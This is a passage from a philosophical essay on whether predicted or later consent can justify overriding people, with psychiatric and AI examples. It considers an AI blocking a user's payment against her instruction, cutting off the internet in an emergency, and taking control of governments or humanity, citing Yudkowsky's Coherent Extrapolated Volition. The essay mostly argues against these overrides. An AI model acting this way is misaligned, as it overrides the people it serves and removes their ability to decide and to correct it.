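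People can also approve of an intervention's aim but reject its means. Katsakou later interviewed involuntary patients and found that some believed they had needed urgent treatment and that hospital had kept things from getting worse, but thought a shorter voluntary stay or help at home might have worked as well. *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* (2026) found similarly mixed views among patients with severe eating disorders. Most of their memories of hospital were negative, but many still acknowledged that it had been necessary, especially to get them fed. Similarly, the woman might be grateful that the AI noticed the lost lease but think it should have sent her a message.

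The most favourable reports concern young people with anorexia. *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people* (2026), a literature review, cites several papers in which patients were grateful for compulsory treatment once they were recovering, particularly if they had good relationships with their families and the people treating them. By contrast, Linstow and Urfer-Parnas (2025), in *Involuntay hospitalization for purpose of treatment*, interviewed nine Danish patients with schizophrenia, none of whom regarded their detention as wholly necessary or as an act of care. Some felt better, but credited conversations with staff and other patients. Nine people are too few to estimate how often patients later approve, but their accounts show that patients can improve, which is what doctors can forecast best, without approving of their detention.

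### Who answers, and when

These percentages all leave out the people who did not answer. In the English project, 778 patients took part at the start, and researchers reached 396 of them a year later. If 40 per cent of those 396 approved (about 158 people), the share among all 778 could be anywhere from 20 per cent, if every missing patient disapproved, to 69 per cent, if they all approved. The true figure is probably far from both limits. More than a third of Gardner and colleagues' patients could not be reached, mostly because the researchers couldn't locate them, but those patients had given much the same answers at admission as the rest. Still, people who are angry with a hospital have a reason to avoid its researchers, and half of the eligible English patients never joined the project.

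If a patient approves while still very ill, the approval may deserve no more weight than the earlier refusal. Researchers at the Maudsley Hospital in London therefore tested patients' decision-making capacity, meaning their ability to understand, weigh and express a choice about treatment. Of 115 newly admitted patients who lacked capacity, they saw 94 again after a month, or at discharge if that came sooner. By then 35 had regained capacity, and 29 of these (83 per cent) said that the right decisions had been made on their behalf. Among the patients who had not regained capacity and were able to answer, 20 of 49 agreed.

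This is the best psychiatric evidence for subsequent consent. The patients could not decide at the time but could later, and most of them then agreed with the doctors, including most of the 21 whom the hospital had detained. But a doctor on the day of admission doesn't know who will recover, so the doctor should use the approval rate for both groups together, which was 58 per cent (49 of the 84 patients who answered).

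The capacity test may also bias the result. It covers whether a patient appreciates her illness and how treatment might help, so a patient who still disputes the diagnosis is less likely to pass. The researchers were therefore measuring agreement among patients who had to agree with their doctors to some extent to be included. In any case, the woman with the savings never lost capacity, so an AI that expects her to approve later is predicting a change of mind.

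Many of the patients also answered while the hospital still had power over them. A person on a locked ward may think that saying she approves will get her home sooner. The Maudsley researchers stressed their independence from the doctors, but the South African patients heard about the study from the doctor who was discharging them. Gardner and colleagues waited until everyone was back in the community and under no legal compulsion. An AI that asks the woman whether she minded the block will usually still be running her accounts.

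Even an answer given freely may not be the patient's own assessment. A patient in *Clinical treatment interventions in personal recovery stories* (2025) says that a forced admission had to happen, adding, "If everyone says so, then who am I?" The patient had apparently been too confused to remember much and was relying on what others said. That was sensible, but it means the approval repeats the judgment of the people who carried out the admission.

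### Guessing what one person would choose

The AI has to predict whether one woman will later approve, but the finding that 60 per cent of patients approve describes only the group. The English researchers looked for features that predicted later approval. Diagnosis and severity of symptoms did not, but satisfaction with care in the first week did, and each extra point on a ten-point scale raised the odds of approval by 27 per cent. This is useful to a hospital that wants to improve care, but it cannot help an AI decide whether to override someone, because satisfaction with care can be measured only after the override has begun.

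Relatives often have to say what a patient would want. Researchers test their accuracy by giving patient and relative the same hypothetical scenarios and comparing their answers. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled 16 of these studies, with nearly 20,000 pairs of answers, and found that relatives predicted the patient's choice correctly 68 per cent of the time. They were no more accurate when the patient had chosen them for the role or when the two had already discussed treatment.

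Software might improve these predictions. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann et al., 2024) proposes training a language model on a patient's own material, such as her past treatment decisions, and using it to predict what she would choose. Earlier designs would have relied on the preferences of people of similar age and background. Critics objected that a person's values are not the average of her demographic group's, and the personalised version is meant to answer them. The proposal is for patients who have lost the ability to decide, and it does not suggest using the prediction to override a patient who is awake and refusing.

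The closest tests of whether consent can be predicted come from attempts to simulate particular people. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each, gave each transcript to a language model, and had the model answer a long social survey as that person. The model matched about 69 per cent of the person's answers. When the participants retook the survey two weeks later, they matched only about 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. This inconsistency limits how accurate any forecast can be, however good the model, because there is no single answer to predict when a person's answer changes within two weeks.

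*A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) used survey records from a large American panel to simulate its members, then compared the simulations with the real people in 19 new studies. The correlation between simulated and real answers averaged about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Detailed personal data helped the models predict which people would score higher than others, but did little to help them predict a person's exact answer. Newer models may well do much better.

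All of these tests compare a guess with something a person actually said. If the missing fact is small, such as a lost lease, a developer can tell some customers and see what they do. But a claim about what people would say if fully informed usually can't be tested this way, so an AI could be wrong about it for years without its test scores falling.

### A refusal is evidence

The forecaster also knows that this person has refused, which group figures leave out. Suppose that 900 of a company's 1,000 customers would agree to a block on a certain kind of payment if they knew the relevant facts, and that 90 of these 900 refuse now, through ignorance or haste. Of the 100 who would not agree even if informed, 90 also refuse now. Only half of the 180 refusals therefore come from people who would agree if informed.

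Among customers who refuse now, the share who would agree if informed is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b), where p is the share of all customers who would agree if informed, a is the share of that group who refuse now, and b is the share of the remaining customers who refuse now. In the company's case, this comes to one in two. The company can truthfully say that nine in ten of its customers would agree if informed, but it overrides only the customers who refuse.

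The results for Gardner and colleagues' patients were very close to these invented numbers. The patients' later belief that they had needed the hospital is not informed consent, but it can serve as a proxy here. Of the 262 patients who answered the question both times, 222 (85 per cent) said the second time that they had needed to be there. Only 15 per cent of these 222 had denied it at admission, compared with 78 per cent of the other 40. Of all the patients who had denied it at admission, 52 per cent later changed their minds. A hospital that cited the 85 per cent figure to justify detention would be relying mostly on patients who had not denied needing to be there in the first place.

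The result depends heavily on the inputs:

| Would agree if informed | Of these, refuse now | Of the others, refuse now | Refusers who would have agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| 99% | 10% | 90% | 92% |
| 70% | 10% | 90% | 21% |
| 90% | 2% | 90% | 17% |
| 90% | 85% | 90% | 89% |

The second row is like Mill's bridge, since almost nobody wants to fall into a river, and a man who pushes past the officer probably still doesn't know about the planks. The last two rows differ only in how many of the people who would agree are refusing now, which matches the difference between variants (b) and (a) of the restaurant case.

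The more a person already knows, the stronger her refusal is as evidence that she would not consent. In variant (b) the woman has read the accounts. Most people who would agree to a block after reading them would not then try to send the money, so a customer who still tries very likely means it, and only about one in six such customers would have agreed to a block. In variant (a) nobody outside the landlord's office knows about the lease. People who would change their minds on hearing of it send the money almost as readily as people who wouldn't, so her instruction is weak evidence of which kind of customer she is, and the forecast that she would agree to a block stays close to 90 per cent.

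Evidence about a particular customer can greatly change an AI's estimate of whether she would have agreed, but the estimate has to start from the share of refusers who would have. In the fourth row, 108 of every 1,000 customers refuse, of whom 18 would have agreed and 90 would not. Suppose the AI's predictor is right about 85 per cent of the people in each group, which is far better than relatives managed. It will correctly pick out about 15 of the 18, and wrongly pick out about 14 of the 90. When it predicts that a customer who refused would have agreed, it is therefore right only slightly more than half the time.

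Overall accuracy can hide this completely. In the first example, a program that predicts "she would agree" for every customer is right nine times in ten without using any information about them. Among the customers whose payments it would block, it is no more accurate than a coin flip. A developer who wants to defend overrides by prediction therefore needs to measure accuracy among people who have refused, by giving them the facts, asking them again and comparing their answers with the predictions. A developer who can do that for a test can usually give the customer in question the facts and ask again too.

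### Telling her and asking

The forecast is most accurate in variant (a), but asking the customer still works better. Of 1,000 customers like those in the last row, 855 tell the AI to pay. If it blocks all 855 payments, it is right about 765 customers and overrides 90 who would want to pay even if they knew about the lease. If it instead writes "The landlord is not renewing the lease. Do you still want to pay?", the 765 cancel, the 90 confirm, and it overrides nobody. Blocking payments could match this result only if the AI predicted every customer's answer correctly.

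Prediction is still useful for deciding when to ask. Blocking her choice would require a very confident forecast, if any forecast could justify it, but a question imposes so little on her that a one-in-six chance of changing her mind is enough. Even in variant (b), the AI might reasonably ask her once whether she has thought about what she will live on. If she says yes, asking again every morning would be pressure, and a change in her answer would then be evidence that she had lost patience rather than reconsidered.

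Sometimes a person can't be asked for consent, because there are only seconds to act or because they are too ill to understand. People who know this may happen can say beforehand what they want. Some psychiatric patients make self-binding directives, which instruct doctors to overrule the refusals they expect to give in a future episode. *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) draws on a survey of 932 people with the condition, of whom 77 per cent thought such directives were a good idea and 10 per cent rejected them. Of the 463 supporters who gave clear reasons, 89 per cent mentioned that illness distorts their thinking. Many of the opponents who gave reasons said that what they think when unwell is still valid, or that such a directive would infringe their rights.

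Only 5.6 per cent of the people whom the organisers emailed completed a questionnaire, so the 77 per cent may not hold for everyone with bipolar disorder. But a doctor who has a patient's own directive doesn't need the percentage. If he went by the survey alone, he would treat the one in ten who rejected the idea the same as the rest. He can find out whether a patient rejects it by asking her while she is well.

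The AI could have done something similar in September, before the brother called, by asking the woman whether to hold any large payment to her family overnight. The devoted sister would probably have said no, and the guilty sister might have said yes with relief.

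## Could either kind of consent license an AI to overrule a whole population?

An AI that manages one woman's savings can ask her and wait for her answer before acting. A far more powerful system might act on everybody at once, for instance by shutting down an industry or taking over the work of governments, and most of the people affected would never have dealt with it before. Its defenders could make the same two arguments, that humanity would agree if it understood or that humanity will be grateful in the end.

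### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked what goal people should give the first AI much more intelligent than they are. He thought its programmers had no right to choose for everyone and would probably choose badly, so he wanted the AI to work out its goal from what people themselves want.

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses that the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his volition is to take box B, since he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was. Working out Fred's volition requires adding only one fact, like the lost lease in the restaurant case. For humanity as a whole, Yudkowsky went much further. He proposed that an AI predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the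 people they wish to be, and had grown up longer together, and then act where those wishes agree.

Yudkowsky measures the distance between a person and their extrapolated volition by how hard it would be to explain the volition to them. At a short distance, the person would agree as soon as they were told. At a medium distance, they would need a long education first, and at a long distance, they could not understand it at all.

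Yudkowsky's standard of agreement counts how strong and clear people's preferences are as well as how many people share them, so a weak, confused preference held by 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10 per cent. It should also take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If people's remote future selves will probably treasure cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive today could understand, Yudkowsky thinks the AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably should stop people from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If people's wishes turn out too chaotic to predict, the AI should shut down safely instead of guessing. That could well happen, since LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists the possibility that human values never converge among the proposal's main problems.

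These rules would give objectors a good deal of protection, but Yudkowsky began to doubt them within days. A rule that requires compromise is very hard to remove, because removing it also takes a compromise. He came to think that a large enough agreement should be able to rewrite the AI's whole design. He admitted that 80 per cent of humanity might then vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent, and his main safeguard was a person who could turn the AI off.

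### Does it claim anyone's permission?

We can read this proposal as a group's hypothetical consent, since the AI acts on what everyone would say under better conditions, but Yudkowsky does not use it that way. He writes that the result would have "no moral authority" and that nobody would have to change their opinions to match it. He saw it as a way for programmers to help people without imposing their own morals, and to give humanity time to grow up.

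Yudkowsky's rule for dealings between friends is much stricter. If Fred says that he has heard the argument and still disagrees, Yudkowsky thinks "that settles it", and he would not believe a politician who claimed to follow Fred's volition while Fred was protesting. His reasons are that people are bad at working out what others would want and too fond of meddling. An AI might have neither fault, which is partly why he allows it to go further. But a person who thinks the decision is hers can object to being overruled even by someone accurate and well-motivated, and Yudkowsky's reasons don't address that objection.

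In a mailing-list message the following month, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition". This comes close to what Berlin objected to in the "real will". An AI that regards itself as humanity's own will, if only roughly, has little reason to think it is overruling people who object. Yudkowsky thought the AI should say nothing to people who disagreed with it, because arguing with them would make them dependent on it for answers. He did expect it to respond to large-scale objections ("If we scream, the rules change"), though one person's objection would presumably change nothing.

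Christian Rovner, one of Yudkowsky's questioners, was uncomfortable that the AI could coerce individuals. Yudkowsky replied that programmers who wrote a list of rights into the AI would be imposing their own view on humanity, and that if he wrote ten rights himself he would get at least three wrong. He also thought it more cautious to start from humanity's shared wishes, because the AI could later decide to grant each person a separate wish. An AI that started from separate wishes could never switch back, since no individual has the power to change the rules for everyone. He granted that his design is wrong if libertarians are right about coercion.

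This is a decent argument for a programmer who must choose between two designs, but it is much less useful to someone who asks why either design should have any power over her.

### From one person to eight billion

An AI that is 99 per cent sure one woman would agree to some act if she were fully informed probably wrongs nobody by going ahead. But if it knows that 99 per cent of eight billion people would agree if fully informed, it also knows that 80 million would not. The other 7.92 billion cannot consent for them, just as the woman's brother could not consent for her.

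A defender might point out that some decisions have to be the same for everyone. A dangerous technology either exists or it doesn't, so some people will live with a result they would have refused. If the 80 million could veto everything, nearly eight billion people would go without something they would choose. This is a serious point, and every government relies on something like it. But it supports counting votes or weighing interests, neither of which is consent. It also doesn't apply when an AI can act on some people and not others. An AI offering free medical monitoring that almost everyone would want, for example, could leave out the people who refused.

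Later approval raises a different problem, because an AI that took control of the whole world would leave nobody for comparison. With involuntary patients, researchers could at least compare wards and countries. If 95 per cent of people approved of the takeover twenty years later, nobody could tell how many would have approved of a worse ruler after the same time. Many of those people would also have been born since the takeover. Like the young mother in Harman's example, they would have a reason to be glad of it that is unrelated to whether it was a good choice, since most of them would never have existed without it.

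Yudkowsky saw that asking people beforehand has its own difficulty. Someone from 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might be glad that slavery had ended but horrified by interracial marriage. He thought any future, however good, would contain something to horrify people now. So he considered appointing a Last Judge, a tolerant person who would look at the AI's forecast of the outcome and answer yes or no before anyone switched it on for good. The judge might well catch a disaster, but their yes would be the actual consent of only one person.

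If an act cannot be undone, asking people to consent to it later is also pointless. The law of agency lets a principal reject what her agent did without authority, but people who refused to ratify a completed takeover would go on living under it. In Yudkowsky's proposal, the programmers could stop the AI at any time up to a certain point, after which he thought they would have to set it irrevocably in motion. The AI might still change its rules if enough people objected, but the AI itself would measure their objections. An AI in that position could learn from people's answers how to treat them better, but it could not describe their approval as consent if refusing would have made no difference.

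### Being ruled by a good forecaster

Political philosophers have long faced a similar problem with governments, because most citizens never agreed to be governed. Edmundson (2011), in *Consent & Its Cousins*, calls this the "problem of massive nonconsent" and observes that attempts to solve it with tacit or hypothetical consent have seemed untrue to the idea of willing agreement.

Enoch defends hypothetical consent in some dealings between individuals, but he thinks it cannot justify overruling people in politics. He imagines a real political disagreement that has reached an impasse. One side forces its policy on the other and says this does not affect the losers' liberty, because their own deeper commitments support the policy. Enoch finds this claim "entirely ludicrous". In politics, people care about living by their commitments, but they also care very much about who decides. He accepts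 that matching everyone's deep commitments would count in favour of a political system. Yet a dictatorship that did so while giving people no say would still be a dictatorship. If he is right, an AI that perfectly carried out humanity's extrapolated wishes would still be a dictator, though an unusually good one.

In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, the political philosopher David Estlund (2005) starts from the fact that consent is sometimes void, for example when given under duress, and asks why refusal should never be void too. He defines authority as the moral power to require people to do things by telling them to. He proposes that when it would be wrong for a person to refuse someone's authority, her refusal is often void, and she has the same duties as if she had agreed, though she has not. He calls this "normative consent".

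In Estlund's example, a flight attendant trying to help the injured after a plane crash tells a passenger, Joe, to do as she says, and he refuses. Estlund thinks it would be absurd if Joe escaped his duty to obey just by being despicable. The duty even applies to some of her mistaken orders. If she sends Joe for bandages when he correctly thinks that water is more urgent, he should normally still fetch the bandages, because she is in charge.

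Estlund's theory of normative consent might let an AI in an emergency tell people to unplug their machines, and they might be wrong to ignore it, but it would not let the AI switch the machines off itself. The AI could claim, like the flight attendant, that anyone who refused its instructions would be refusing wrongly. But Estlund notes that a void refusal of authority only puts a person under a duty to obey, and doesn't permit anyone to interfere with her body or property. Some wrongful refusals aren't void at all. If a man has borrowed his friend's car several times and wrongly refuses to lend the friend his own, the friend still may not take it, and wrongful refusals of sex also keep their full force. Estlund admits that he has no general rule for when a wrongful refusal is void. An override like the one that blocked the restaurant payment needs a permission to interfere that his theory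 doesn't provide.

Enoch counts Gopal Sreenivasan, who published a comment on Estlund in 2009, among the philosophers who press the worry behind the Transitivity Argument, that the imagined agreement adds no justification of its own. Enoch thinks Estlund is especially open to this worry because a theory about what people *ought* to agree to is already about their reasons. If Joe should agree to obey because injured people need help, perhaps he should obey for that reason, whether or not he should have agreed. Estlund replies that whether Joe should agree and whether he should obey are separate questions. Before deciding whether a car's owner has any authority over him, a passenger can see that it would be rude to refuse the owner's requests about looking after the car. On Estlund's view, the facts make refusal wrong and the wrongness of refusing creates the authority, but it doesn't follow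 that the facts alone would have created it.

Normative consent seems to add at most one thing to the need for help, a duty to obey the person in charge even when they are mistaken. That duty is reasonable when a trained attendant is in charge in the hour after a crash. If an AI governed everyone, people would have to go along with its errors, and it is hard to see why refusing to accept such a duty would be wrong. Estlund doesn't think that a goal's value is enough to give anyone authority. Even if some religion is true and a new temple would be wonderful, its priests can't order strangers to help build it.

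Estlund also rejects rule by the wise. His *Reply to Commentators* (2009) defends a requirement that political justifications be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, and applies it to a proposal to give educated people extra votes. Educated people might govern better, but others can reasonably dispute any test for picking them out. He says of those who would rule others without a justification the others can accept, "They might be correct, but what makes them boss?" Enoch thinks the requirement is poorly supported, and Estlund concedes that he argues for it mostly by answering objections. His question still applies to an AI. People can check that an AI is better than they are at mathematics, but they have no agreed way to check that it is better at judging what matters.

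### An emergency with no time to ask

Everything so far has concerned an AI that has time. Suppose instead that an AI monitoring internet traffic finds a worm, a program that copies itself between machines, in the control systems of chemical plants on every continent. In four minutes the worm will open the valves and kill millions of people. The AI can stop it only by cutting off the internet everywhere for six hours, and it has no time to warn anyone. Nearly everybody would agree to the shutdown if they knew, and nearly everybody will approve by the next day, when engineers have analyzed the worm and confirmed what it was about to do.

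I expect most readers would want the AI to cut the connection. Mill's bridge example is persuasive because the harm is certain, nobody wants it, and there is no time for a warning, and all three are true here. The engineers also give people a reason to approve that doesn't come from the AI.

But the officer at the bridge stops and saves the same man, whereas the AI that stops the worm protects some people by harming others. A man in a remote village, far from any chemical plant, might be in surgery while a specialist guides his surgeon over a video link. Cutting the connection may kill him. Even if he knew all the facts, he would not agree to this unless he were willing to die for strangers. The AI has to justify risking his life to save millions, and perhaps it can, but their gratitude does not amount to his consent. The AI hardly needs consent from people who lose only an afternoon's work,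 just as police can close a street to stop a poisoning without asking what the pedestrians would say if fully informed.

Mill's permission also ends once a warning is possible. After six hours the AI can restore the connection and publish what it found. If it then kept control of the network in case another worm appeared, it would have time to ask people for their consent, so the emergency would no longer justify acting without it.

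Mistakes matter more the longer the AI stays in control. Suppose a threat like this arises on one day in 10,000, and the AI always detects it but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. Over 10,000 days it would sound about eleven alarms, ten of them false. If each alarm leads to a six-hour interruption, people could find out about the false ones and demand a better detector. But the first alarm will probably be false, and if it leads to permanent control, the AI will also control the evidence of whether the threat was real.

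The best argument for lasting control is that some dangers might not pass. Perhaps anyone with a cheap machine could make a deadly virus, and publishing the details would tell people how. Then the AI couldn't lift its controls even briefly, or explain them in full. Even so, it could tell people that such a danger exists, show the evidence to inspectors they trusted, and ask people which controls they would accept. The need to keep the method secret seems a poor reason to hide the fact that the AI is in charge.

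People could also settle such things in advance, as the woman could have agreed in September to a hold on large payments. Many constitutions let a government take emergency powers for a fixed period, after which they lapse unless a legislature renews them. Tan and colleagues similarly object to aligning one powerful AI with humanity's combined preferences. They would rather have many AI systems, each following standards that the people it affects have negotiated and accepted. Those standards could include a power to cut off the internet for six hours. People would actually have made such an agreement and could change it, though not every individual would have consented to it.

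### Welfare or consent

Suppose an AI that wants as much welfare as possible calculates that it could end war and poverty by taking control of the world's governments. It also argues that people would consent if they understood, and will approve once they see the results. If the gain in welfare is enough to justify taking control, the appeal to consent adds nothing. If taking control requires people's consent, the gain in welfare is not enough, and the AI still lacks their consent because it has only predicted it.

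We can test whether the AI is relying on consent by supposing it had forecast that fully informed people would rather live in a poorer world that they governed themselves. If it would take control anyway, it was never relying on consent. If it would hold back, it thinks people's own decision matters, and it should explain why it did not ask them.

A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one that produces the most welfare, can readily accept that consent adds nothing. On this view, people's agreement matters only for its effects. Overruling people tends to make them worse off, because they usually know their own interests and hate being pushed around. The AI should count all of that, including the humiliation of the 80 million who object. If total welfare would still be far higher, the utilitarian will say, then insisting on permission means letting people die in wars for the sake of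 a procedure, and those people haven't consented to that either.

That last point is hard to answer, and anyone who puts sovereignty first has to accept that some people will be worse off as a result. But the utilitarian's argument assumes that the AI's calculation is right, and the robots in Milli and colleagues' model could do harm by overlooking something a person cared about. An AI that made this mistake with one woman's savings would harm her and perhaps her brother. If it made the same mistake about humanity, there might be nobody left with the power to correct it. A utilitarian designer therefore has good reason not to build an AI that takes control whenever it calculates that doing so would be best, even if she believes that a perfectly informed being should.

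The dilemma may also be too simple. Enoch points out that consent can make an act less wrong without making it permissible. Even if boxing is wrong, for example, the punches are less wrong when both people have agreed to fight. Perhaps hypothetical consent can reduce a wrong in the same way, and a large enough gain in welfare can outweigh what remains. On that view, people's likely agreement would count for something in the worm case, where the AI takes six hours from them and then gives their choices back. It would count for much less in a takeover, because the main complaint there is that people no longer decide, and Enoch thinks hypothetical consent does not answer that complaint.
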